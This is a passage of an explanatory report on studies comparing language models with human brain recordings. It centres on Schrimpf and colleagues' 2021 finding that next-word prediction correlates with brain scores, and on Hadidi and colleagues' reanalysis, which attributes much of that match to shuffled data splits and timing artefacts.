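# Next-word prediction and how well language models match human brain responses

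## How is a language model compared with a brain?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to words. Most current models learn by repeatedly predicting the next word. To compare a model with a brain, neuroscientists give the same text to the model and to a person whose brain activity they are recording, then test whether the numbers inside the model can predict that activity. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) surveys over 30 studies that link language models and brain recordings. In one of the earliest, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) predicted brain images for 60 nouns from counts of which words tend to occur together.

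In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models and reported that the better a model predicts the next word, the better its internal activity predicts human brain responses. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. The result can change depending on how researchers choose to measure word prediction and brain prediction.

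### What the model computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and researchers compare them with brain responses. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is used often in this research, has 48 layers, each with 1,600 activations per token.

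Models differ in how much of the surrounding text goes into a word's vector. A static word embedding, such as GloVe or word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. In a contextual model, the vector depends on the surrounding text. Some contextual models are recurrent networks, which process words in order and keep a running summary of the earlier ones. Most are transformers, which compute each token's vector directly from the vectors of many other tokens.

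Transformers come in two kinds. Unidirectional models, such as GPT-2, use only the preceding text and are trained to predict the next word. Bidirectional models, such as BERT, use the text on both sides and are trained to fill in missing words. Schrimpf and colleagues considered GPT-2 the more plausible model of human comprehension, partly because a listener has not yet heard the rest of the sentence. Researchers also test untrained models, which still have their initial random weights, to find out how much of a match comes from the network's design alone.

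### How well a model predicts words

The usual measure of next-word prediction is perplexity. The researcher runs the model through a text it did not train on and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For a text of N words:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(wordᵢ | preceding words)

H is the average number of bits of surprise per word. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave the true words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every true word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

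Static embeddings and bidirectional models do not come with next-word probabilities, which makes them hard to compare with other models on next-word prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore kept every model's weights fixed and trained a linear layer on top to predict the next word, using 720 Wikipedia articles. This procedure is the same for all the models, but it gives worse perplexities than they can reach with full training on the task.

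### How researchers record the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 2 mm on a side, and commonly takes one image every 2 seconds, during which a speaker says about five words. The blood response arrives seconds after a word and lingers, and Karamolegkou and colleagues put fMRI's time resolution at 3 to 6 seconds. An fMRI measurement therefore mixes the responses to several words.

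Electrocorticography (ECoG) is much faster. It uses electrodes that surgeons implant on the surface of the brain in some patients with epilepsy as part of their treatment. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition from Neural Signals*, the electrodes stay in place for a few days to a couple of weeks, during which patients can volunteer for experiments. ECoG records hundreds of samples a second or more, enough to measure the response to each word separately. Researchers usually use the strength of the signal at frequencies above roughly 70 cycles per second, the "high-gamma" range. *Converging Evidence From Electrocorticography and BOLD fMRI for a Sharp Functional Boundary* describes this as the part of the ECoG signal most closely associated with both the firing of nerve cells and the fMRI response.

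The drawback of ECoG is that patients are few and doctors place the electrodes according to clinical need. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) released recordings from nine people, with 1,330 electrodes in total, in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*. The ECoG data in the 2021 study came from five patients and 97 electrodes that respond to language, 47 of them in one patient.

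### Where in the brain they look

Most of the comparisons in this report concern the language network, a set of areas on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes, in the left hemisphere for most people. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe how these areas respond to spoken, written and signed language alike. Their locations vary somewhat from person to person, and they lie next to areas with other functions, such as perceiving speech sounds. Lining up many brains and averaging them point by point therefore blurs neighbouring areas together.

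Researchers can find the language network separately in each person with a short test called a localizer. In the version treated as standard in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants read ordinary sentences, such as one about a politician whose speech was too long, as well as series of pronounceable nonwords, such as "tuping" and "cusarists". Both tasks involve reading strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Within each of several broad regions where the network usually lies, the researchers keep the 10% of voxels whose response to sentences most exceeds their response to nonwords. A standard run takes about six minutes.

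Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a single localized language network, and the correspondence *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025) argues against it. Either way, a brain score from the language network applies only to the voxels or electrodes measured there, and a model might do better or worse elsewhere in the brain.

### From activations to predicted brain responses

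Researchers compare a language model with a brain by fitting an encoding model, a regression that maps features of a stimulus, here the language model's activations, to measured brain responses. In one of the 2021 study's fMRI experiments, nine participants each read 384 sentences, arranged in 96 short passages, three times. Averaging the repetitions gave one number per sentence for each voxel.

The researcher then gives the same sentences to the language model, with the earlier sentences of the passage as context, and records the activations in one layer. Each sentence has many tokens but only one brain response per voxel, so the researcher reduces the token vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling. The researcher can keep the last token's vector, or take the mean or sum of all the token vectors. For GPT-2 XL, the result is 1,600 numbers per sentence.

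The blood response measured by fMRI lags behind the words, so analyses of continuous speech also have to account for the delay. Some researchers pair each fMRI image with the text from about 4 seconds earlier. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (2025), Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant instead give the regression several copies of the features at different delays, so that it can fit the lag in each voxel.

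Next comes the regression itself, one for each voxel or electrode. Let y be the list of responses of one voxel, one entry per sentence, and let X be the table of activations, with a row for each sentence and a column for each feature. The regression looks for a list of weights b such that Xb comes close to y. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error:

b̂ = argmin over b of ‖y − Xb‖²

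Researchers deliberately use a simple, linear mapping. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that a flexible nonlinear mapping could predict well by computing information that the features do not represent explicitly. For instance, the pixels of a photograph determine what it shows, but a list of pixel values does not explicitly represent "dog". With a linear mapping, a good prediction depends more on what the features explicitly represent.

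When features outnumber samples, ordinary least squares has infinitely many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and typically they fit it perfectly, including its noise. In the example, a training set of 80% of the sentences has about 307 rows and 1,600 columns. Suppose two features have identical values in the training data, and one of them alone, with a weight of 1, predicts the voxel. Weights of 1,000 and −999 predict it just as well, but they give a wildly wrong prediction for a new sentence where the two features differ slightly.

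Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights:

b̂ = argmin over b of ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The solution is b̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. XᵀX has no inverse when there are more features than samples, but adding any positive λ to its diagonal makes it invertible. In the two-feature case, ridge regression splits the weight evenly, giving each feature slightly under one half. Because the regression fits noise when λ is too small and shrinks real effects too much when λ is too large, researchers split the training data again, try a range of values, and keep the one that best predicts the held-out part.

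Schrimpf and colleagues used ordinary least squares. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They mostly used ridge regression, which they describe as the standard choice in the field. Standard software for ordinary least squares picks the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly, so the result is less arbitrary than the example suggests, but those weights still reproduce the noise in the training data.

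### From predictions to a brain score

A good fit to the training data proves very little, so the score is calculated on data that the regression has not used. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20%. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time. It matters whether the held-out sentences come from the same passages as training sentences.

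The score is usually a Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly across the held-out sentences and 0 if they are linearly unrelated. Some analyses instead use R², which compares the squared error of the predictions with the squared error from always guessing the mean response. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than that guess. With either measure, researchers combine the results for many voxels and several people into one number, called the model's brain score or neural predictivity.

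Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same person reading the same sentence twice produces two different responses. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score any model could reach given this noise. Researchers can calculate it by splitting the repetitions of the same stimuli in half, correlating the halves, and correcting for the smaller amount of data in each half. Schrimpf and colleagues instead predicted one participant's responses from those of the others, and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. Their ceilings were 0.32 for the passages in the example, 0.20 for a set of fMRI recordings of stories, and 0.17 for ECoG.

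They then divided each raw score by the ceiling. A model with a raw correlation of 0.24 on the passages gets 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so this model accounts for about 6% of the variance in the recorded signal, out of roughly 10% that the ceiling allows, rather than three quarters of the brain's activity.

The ceiling is uncertain. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) shows that different ways of estimating it rest on different assumptions about the noise and can disagree. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.40, the same model would score 0.60. This uncertainty affects any claim that a model explains nearly everything there is to explain. It doesn't change how models rank within one dataset, because every model's score is divided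 by the same ceiling. Researchers often skip the division and report the raw correlation.

Each layer of a model has its own activations and so its own score, and researchers usually report the best layer's score. Choosing that layer on the same held-out data used to compute the score slightly inflates it, and more so for models with many layers. When Hadidi and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation data instead, their results barely changed.

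### Two different questions

A brain score above zero means that a model predicts brain activity to some degree, so some of the information in its activations is also present in the brain response. This is a fairly modest conclusion, because sentence length alone would produce a positive score in any voxel that responds more to longer sentences. Untrained language models can also score above zero, since the regression is still fitted to brain data.

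The 2021 claim about prediction concerns a second question, which is whether models that predict the next word better also have higher brain scores. Each data point is a whole model, plotted by its perplexity and its brain score. For example, three models could have perplexities of 20, 40 and 80 and brain scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30. All three would predict brain responses about equally well, even though they differ in how well they predict words. Hadidi and colleagues report a pattern of this sort in their reanalysis of the 2021 recordings. GPT-2 XL still predicts held-out brain responses, but the correlation between word prediction and brain score across contextual models is not significant.

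The second question is also harder to answer with confidence. More participants and sentences make each brain score more precise, but they do not add models. Forty-three models give at most 43 data points, and many of the models are different sizes of the same few designs, so they provide less evidence than 43 independent models would.

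## What did the 2021 study find?

Across 43 language models, Schrimpf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain responses. They based the study on earlier research into vision. Martin Schrimpf was then a graduate student at MIT in James DiCarlo's laboratory, which studies how the brain recognises objects. In the team's video about the paper, Evelina Fedorenko, a senior author, recalls thinking that the plan to use the same methods on language was "absolutely crazy".

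### The earlier result in vision

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded 168 neurons in monkeys looking at 5,760 images of objects such as faces, chairs and boats. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The researchers then gave the same images to thousands of convolutional neural networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position.

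For each network, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort the images into eight categories from the network's output. They also fitted a linear regression to predict each neuron's response from that output and tested it on new images, much as researchers now do to get a language model's brain score. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, recognition accuracy correlated with how well the network predicted the neurons' responses (r = 0.55).

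Yamins and colleagues also ran an automatic search for networks that recognised objects better, without using any brain data. Among the 2,043 networks from this search, the correlation was 0.78. The best of them predicted the neurons as well as networks that a separate search had picked for that purpose. However, an idealised model that always had the right category predicted the neurons less well than the team's best network did. The team concluded that pressure to recognise objects well had directly shaped this part of the brain.

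Schrimpf and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language, with next-word prediction in place of object recognition. If one task has shaped both a brain area and a set of models, the models that do that task better should match the brain area more closely, and skill at other tasks should matter less.

### The models

Three of the 43 models are static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and ETM) and two are recurrent networks. The other 38 are transformers, including several versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT. Hadidi and colleagues count 29 of the transformers as bidirectional and 9 as unidirectional, including three that the 2021 study had wrongly labelled as bidirectional.

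Yamins and colleagues could generate as many networks as they liked and optimise them for better recognition. Schrimpf and colleagues used existing models built by other people, which differed in size, design, training text and training task. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues later pointed out in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) that so many simultaneous differences make it hard to attribute a model's success to any one property.

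### The brain recordings

All three sets of brain recordings came from earlier experiments, and researchers refer to each by its first author and year.

| | Pereira2018 | Fedorenko2016 | Blank2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | fMRI | ECoG | fMRI |
| Participants | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Material | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | 52 sentences, read one word at a time | 8 stories of about 5 minutes, heard |
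| One measurement per | sentence (627) | word (416) | 2 seconds of story (1,317) |
| Noise ceiling | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Pereira2018 combines two experiments from *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wanted to work out what a person was reading about from their brain activity, so they chose passages on a wide range of subjects. One experiment used 96 encyclopedia-style passages, four per topic, such as clarinet, accordion, piano and violin for musical instruments. The other used 72 passages, a third of them short narratives. Each sentence stayed on the screen for 4 seconds. These recordings are the most reliable because participants read everything three times, and Schrimpf and colleagues gave them the most weight.

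The ECoG recordings come from a study by Fedorenko and co-workers (2016) of how the brain builds up the meaning of a sentence. Every sentence was eight words long, and each word appeared for 450 or 700 milliseconds. For each word, the data contain each electrode's average signal while the word was on the screen.

Participants in Blank2014 listened to stories from a collection described in *The Natural Stories corpus* (Futrell, Gibson and colleagues, 2020). The stories are fairy tales and other short texts, edited to include many rare grammatical constructions while still sounding fluent. The data here are coarser in space because the researchers averaged the signal across voxels within each of 12 language regions per person, which gives 60 regions in all.

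Schrimpf and colleagues later found a mistake in how they had used Pereira2018. They gave the models each sentence with the earlier passages on the same topic as context, in a fixed order, but the participants had read the passages in random order. Schrimpf reports in *neural-nlp*, the code released with the paper, that the models' brain scores with the corrected context correlate very closely with the original ones and that the error does not affect the results.

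### How well the best models predicted the brain

GPT-2 XL had the highest brain scores overall. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, whereas earlier models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. It reached 32% on Blank2014, still among the best results. Transformers generally did better than recurrent networks and static embeddings, and larger models did better than smaller ones. GloVe did poorly on all three datasets.

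These percentages are relative to low ceilings. The raw correlations are about 0.32 on Pereira2018, 0.17 on Fedorenko2016 and 0.06 on Blank2014, so GPT-2 XL accounts for roughly 10%, 3% and 0.4% of the variance in the recorded signals. The 32% for the stories is also a ratio of correlations, so it corresponds to 0.32², or about 10%, of the variance that any model could explain.

Schrimpf and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on the regression by using a second method that involves no fitting. This method tests whether sentences that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activations in the model. The results were consistent with those from the regression. Scores were also higher in the language network than in other parts of the brain.

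Schrimpf and colleagues then tested whether models that score well on one dataset also score well on the others. The models' scores on the two Pereira2018 experiments, which share some participants, correlated at 0.94. Scores on Pereira2018 correlated at 0.50 with those on Fedorenko2016 and at 0.63 with those on Blank2014. The researchers took these correlations as a sign that the scores reflect something general about the models.

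### How the study scored word prediction

To calculate each model's perplexity, Schrimpf and colleagues froze its weights and trained a linear readout on top. The readout assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. They trained it on one part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calculated perplexity on another part.

Freezing the weights helps because the perplexity then describes the same network that the researchers compared with the brain. Retraining the whole network would have changed its activations. Schrimpf and colleagues confirmed that their procedure could reproduce published perplexities when they retrained everything.

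A weakness is that the models did not all predict the same units, because each split the text into tokens in its own way, according to Hadidi and colleagues. A model that splits "clarinet" into two pieces predicts the second piece after seeing the first, which is usually easy. Some of the differences in perplexity may therefore come from how a model divides words rather than how well it predicts them.

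### The correlation between word prediction and brain score

The correlation of 0.44 (p < 0.01) uses each model's brain score averaged across the three datasets. Within individual datasets, the correlation was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014, and positive but not significant for Fedorenko2016.

Squaring 0.44 gives 0.19, so word prediction accounts for about 19% of the variance in brain scores between models. The other 81% comes from other differences between the models and from noise in the scores.

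The correlation is also imprecise, because it rests on only 43 points. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a number z whose error is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.44 and n = 43, z is 0.472 and the standard error is 1/√40, or 0.158. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.162 to 0.782. Converting these limits back into correlations gives about 0.16 to 0.65. Even on this calculation, the true relationship could be anything from weak to fairly strong.

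The calculation also treats the 43 models as independent, although many are versions of the same few designs. If something about GPT-2 other than its word prediction helps it match these recordings, every size of GPT-2 gets a higher brain score, and those scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

The paper's methods section lists 14 kinds of model. If each kind counted as one data point and the correlation were still 0.44, the confidence interval would run from −0.12 to 0.79, which includes zero. This interval is too wide, because two versions of BERT provide more information than one. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two calculations.

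Static embeddings are poor at predicting both words and brain responses, so they could create a correlation even if the other models showed none. Schrimpf and colleagues report that the relationship also holds within each class of model: static embeddings, recurrent networks and transformers. But there are only two recurrent networks, and two points always lie on a straight line. The three static embeddings are also too few to test the claim, which leaves only the transformers. Hadidi and colleagues found no robust correlation among contextual models once they held out whole passages, sentences or stories.

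### Do other language tasks show the same pattern?

A model that predicts words well is often good at other things too, so the correlation alone does not show that word prediction in particular matters. Schrimpf and colleagues also tested the models on tasks from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a standard collection of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are in meaning, and whether one sentence follows from another. As before, they froze the models' weights and trained only a linear readout. Performance on these tasks did not correlate with brain scores, either overall or on any single dataset.

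The comparison between word prediction and the GLUE tasks is the study's main evidence against the idea that better models simply match the brain better. Schrimpf and colleagues describe the difference as highly reliable, with a p-value far below 0.00001. They calculated that p-value by recomputing the correlations 1,000 times, leaving out a random tenth of the models each time, and running a t-test on the results. But all 1,000 recalculations reuse the same 43 models, so doing more would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence. The p-value therefore greatly overstates how certain the difference is, though the difference may be real.

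The GLUE scores may also be a poor measure of what the models can do. Researchers normally retrain the whole model on each GLUE task, but the study trained only a linear readout from frozen weights, which can miss abilities that retraining would bring out. Noise in the GLUE scores would weaken their correlation with brain scores. The study tested word prediction with the same restriction, but this matters less there because many of these models were already trained to predict words.

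### Reading times

People slow down at words they find difficult, so reading times are another measure of how they process language. Schrimpf and colleagues used data from 179 people who read stories online, pressing a button to reveal each word. They fitted a regression from each model's last layer to the reading times and scored it the same way as the brain data, with a ceiling of 0.76. GPT-2 XL and one version of ALBERT, a bidirectional model, came close to that ceiling.

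Models that predicted words better also predicted reading times better (r = 0.67), as did models with higher brain scores (r = 0.65). Performance on GLUE again did not correlate with how well models predicted reading times. In MIT News' *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language*, Schrimpf described word prediction, brain responses and reading times as a connected "triangle".

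The reading times are only partly a separate test, because the ten stories include the eight from Blank2014 and the correlations involve the same 43 models. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues found that untrained models also predicted these reading times well above chance, with either of two kinds of random starting weights. They concluded that a model's success on this test probably has little to do with how it represents language, and they moved the results to their paper's supplement.

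### Untrained models

Schrimpf and colleagues were most surprised by how well untrained models scored. They calculated brain scores for all 43 models with random initial weights, and an untrained GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average across the three datasets. Training raised the models' scores by 53% on average. The gain was largest on Pereira2018, while on the other two datasets training sometimes made no difference or lowered the score.

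Models with high brain scores before training also tended to have high brain scores after training, with a correlation of 0.74. The untrained score accounted for about 55% of the variance in trained scores, while how well a model predicted words accounted for 19%. Design features such as the number of layers also predicted a model's brain score, but the amount of training text did not.

Schrimpf and colleagues checked several ways the untrained models' scores could be an artefact. A regression with 1,600 inputs is flexible enough that the number of features alone might explain the scores, so they replaced GPT-2 XL with random word vectors of the same length. These reached less than 15% of the ceiling on average. They also found little overlap in words and phrases between the training and test sentences, and the untrained models still did well with a similarity-based method that needs no regression.

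They concluded from this that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its match with the brain. They suggested that an untrained transformer blends the vectors of neighbouring words, which might capture the rough gist of a passage. They also compared the random starting state to the structure that evolution gives the brain before a child learns language. Hosseini and colleagues later showed that the choice of random weights also matters. An untrained GPT-2 with the usual starting weights scored well above zero on Pereira2018, but the score fell to about zero when they drew all the weights from a single normal distribution. Hadidi and colleagues attribute the untrained scores to simpler signals, such as a sentence's position in its passage.

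Schrimpf and colleagues gave the untrained models a trained readout and tested them on next-word prediction. The models that predicted better also tended to have higher brain scores. A good design may therefore improve word prediction and brain scores separately, in which case the two would correlate even if learning to predict words didn't make a model more like the brain.

### What the authors concluded

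Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted their results through predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly anticipates what it is about to perceive. In the best-known version, predictive coding, the brain compares each prediction with what happens and uses the error to revise its next predictions. For language, this means a listener's brain prepares for words the speaker has not yet said. Earlier experiments had given this idea some support. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* cites many studies that found that unexpected words produce distinctive electrical responses in the brain.

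The 2021 study gave two reasons for connecting its findings to these theories. Models' brain scores correlated with their performance on next-word prediction but not on the GLUE tasks, and the best-matching models, the GPT-2 family, learn by predicting the next word. The study argued that the human language system, like these models, is optimised for prediction, and that prediction helps it extract meaning.

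They stated this with varying confidence. In the abstract, they presented the results as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". In the discussion, they called the idea that brains and models are both optimised to predict upcoming words "an intriguing possibility", and in the conclusion they called the models viable hypotheses about how the brain does it. The weaker statements fit the evidence better, because the study compared models with one another and did not measure prediction in the brain. A model could match the brain for other reasons, such as having learned features of language that are useful for many purposes.

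Schrimpf and colleagues named several limits themselves:

- **The models were ready-made.** Training many models from scratch on different tasks would separate the effect of the task from the effects of size and design, but it was too expensive. Even that might not settle the matter, because engineers developed today's architectures with word prediction in mind.
- **The recordings were noisy.** In most language experiments, participants see each sentence only once. The best ceiling in the study was 0.32, compared with 0.82 for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.
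- **The models did much worse on stories.** The authors suggested that language models of the time relied on nearby words, while following a story may require a longer context.
- **The study did not match parts of a model to parts of the brain.** In vision, researchers have linked a network's layers to successive areas of the visual cortex. The language network has no similarly agreed division into stages.

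The researchers recommended making new recordings with sentences chosen so that different models predict very different brain responses. Almost any reasonable model may do well on ordinary sentences, which makes it hard to tell which is closest to the brain.

### How MIT and the press presented it

MIT News announced that the internal workings of next-word prediction models resemble those of the brain's language centres, and that the brain may use next-word prediction to drive language processing. It listed GPT-3 among the models, but the paper lists GPT-2. In the same article, Nancy Kanwisher, another of the authors, was more careful, saying that the fit "very indirectly suggests" that the human language system may be predicting what comes next. Joshua Tenenbaum, the other senior author, noted that scientists had not found any brain circuits matching how a transformer processes a long stretch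 of text.

Headlines made bolder claims. Scientific American's title, *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-*, stated the theory as fact, although the article attributes it to the researchers. Slashdot's *Your Brain Uses 'Autocorrect' To Decipher Language* reposted a story from The Debrief, whose headline went on to claim that AI had helped "prove" it.

Fedorenko was more modest in Axios' *AI hints at how the brain processes language* (2021), saying that the study was not direct evidence of how the brain processes language but was "a very suggestive source of evidence" and much more powerful than anything the field had had before. Two Stanford researchers outside the study were also impressed. Daniel Yamins, who had led the 2014 work on vision, saw a kind of convergent evolution, in which engineers and nature had arrived at similar solutions to the same problem. The psychologist Noah Goodman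 told Scientific American that the method was far better than anything before it, but he doubted that the data could explain how people get meaning from language.

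## What besides language processing can raise a brain score?

Sentence length and the time at which the participant read the sentence can both raise a brain score. To measure how much such simple signals contribute, Hadidi and colleagues built baselines from small sets of features with little or no information about language. They compared these baselines with GPT-2 XL on the three datasets from the 2021 study. Their paper extends the group's preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024).

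### Neighbouring measurements resemble each other

Brain responses that are close together in time tend to be similar. This autocorrelation has several causes. The blood response in fMRI is slow, so each measurement overlaps with the next. A reader may also still be thinking about the previous sentence, as Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure*. Much brain activity is unrelated to the text, and Feghhi and colleagues note that such activity can last for a whole passage. If a participant is drowsy during one passage, for example, a voxel may respond less than usual to all four of its sentences.

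Autocorrelation matters here because Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which assigns sentences to the training or test set regardless of the passage they come from. The regression could be trained on sentences 1 and 3 of a passage about clarinets and tested on sentence 2. If sentences 1 and 3 drew low responses, the regression can predict a low response to sentence 2, provided the language model's activations indicate that the three belong together. They do, because the sentences share a subject and the model receives the earlier ones as context for the later ones.

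A contiguous split puts all of a passage's sentences in either the training set or the test set. It keeps each sentence whole for the ECoG recordings and each story whole for the story recordings. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase notes that shuffling causes the same problem with basically any data recorded over time.

Most of the field already used contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other brain recordings and found only one that used shuffled splits. Shuffling was the norm among studies of the three datasets from 2021. Of the eight studies the team identified that used shuffled splits, only the one by Kauf and colleagues clearly stated how it had divided the data.

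The effect also appears in other datasets. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) presents a software library for building encoding models and uses it to compare ways of splitting fMRI recordings into training and test data. It covers two datasets, one of 18 people listening to a 56-minute story and one of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Splitting the recordings into contiguous blocks of time gave substantially lower scores than shuffling them, and scores fell further when the researchers also discarded the measurements next to each boundary between training and test blocks.

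### A baseline built only from timing

The UCLA team built the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM) to find out how high a score timing can produce by itself. The model contains only a record of which measurements were close together within the same passage, sentence or story, and none of the words.

Take two passages, A and B, with three sentences each. The construction starts from an identity matrix, a table with one row and one column per sentence, ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At this stage each sentence has a feature of its own and shares nothing with the others. A Gaussian filter then spreads each 1 to neighbouring sentences in the same passage, with less reaching those further away. For a filter with a width (σ) of one sentence, the weights are e^(−d²/2) for sentences d places apart. Rounded, and ignoring the filter's overall scaling and its treatment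 of passage edges, the result is:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence A1** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sentence A2** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sentence A3** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sentence B1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Sentence B2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Sentence B3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each row is the feature vector of one sentence. Rows from the same passage are similar, while rows from different passages are orthogonal because they share no non-zero columns.

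Now suppose that a shuffled split puts A1 and A3 in the training set and A2 in the test set, and that a voxel responded one unit above its average to both training sentences. The smallest weights that fit these two responses exactly are 0.57, 0.62 and 0.57 on the columns a1, a2 and a3. For A2, these weights give 0.6 × 0.57 + 1 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.57, or about 1.3, so the regression predicts an above-average response. That prediction is correct if the voxel was unusually active throughout passage A, even though the features contain no information about the words of A2.

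The same features are useless with a contiguous split. If the researcher holds out all of passage B, columns b1 to b3 contain only zeros in the training data, so ridge regression gives them zero weight. Columns a1 to a3 get weights, but they are zero for every sentence in B. The regression therefore predicts the voxel's average response for all three sentences in B. This constant prediction cannot track how the recorded responses vary, so OASM scores zero.

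The real versions work the same way but have more rows, with 384 for the larger of the two Pereira2018 experiments. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 filter widths and kept the best because they were also choosing the best of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and this gave both models the same number of chances to do well by luck. In the preprint, the best width for Pereira2018 was 2.2 sentences. Passages there have only three or four sentences, so a filter that wide makes all the sentences in a passage look similar.

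### How OASM compares with GPT-2 XL

Under shuffled splits, OASM roughly matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. The team repeated the comparison using three ways of pooling GPT-2 XL's activations and both ordinary least squares and ridge regression. Ridge regression narrowed the gap on Pereira2018, but GPT-2 XL never significantly outperformed OASM.

On the ECoG and story data, the lack of a significant difference between GPT-2 XL and OASM is weak evidence. Each dataset has only five participants, so the team's test can reach significance only if GPT-2 XL scores higher than OASM in all five. The scores themselves are more persuasive, because a baseline without any words should not come close to a language model on a test of language processing. Under contiguous splits, OASM's scores necessarily dropped to zero. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell, but they stayed significantly above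 OASM's.

Two models can have equal scores and still predict different parts of the brain's activity. The researchers therefore also fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's success OASM could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(baseline)) / R²(language model)

If GPT-2 XL alone has an R² of 0.05, the baseline alone 0.06 and the two together 0.07, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.01 to the baseline. That is 20% of the 0.05 it explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 80%. Adding features can make predictions worse, which would overstate the baseline's share, so the team never let the combined R² fall below that of the language model alone.

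By this measure, OASM accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT-2 XL to OASM significantly improved the predictions in about 20% of voxels in Pereira2018, about 30% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the 60 brain regions in Blank2014.

These percentages do not measure how much of the score is unrelated to language processing. Sentences from one passage are close in time and share a topic, so some of the activity that OASM predicts is probably a response to their content. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object that a shuffled split on these recordings cannot separate the effects of timing and content, so either could explain a high score.

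The ECoG data are least affected, which Feghhi and colleagues suggest is because ECoG signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI signals. Blank2014 is most affected, probably because its measurements are only 2 seconds apart, compared with 8 seconds between the sentences of a Pereira2018 passage. In the preprint, OASM's R² on Blank2014 was about 104 times that of GPT-2 XL, though large ratios are easy to get when the smaller number is close to zero.

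### Shuffling also changes which layer looks best

If shuffling raised every score by the same amount, it would not change how models compare. Hadidi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL by calculating two brain scores for each of its 48 layers, one with a shuffled split and one with a contiguous split, and then correlating the two sets of scores.

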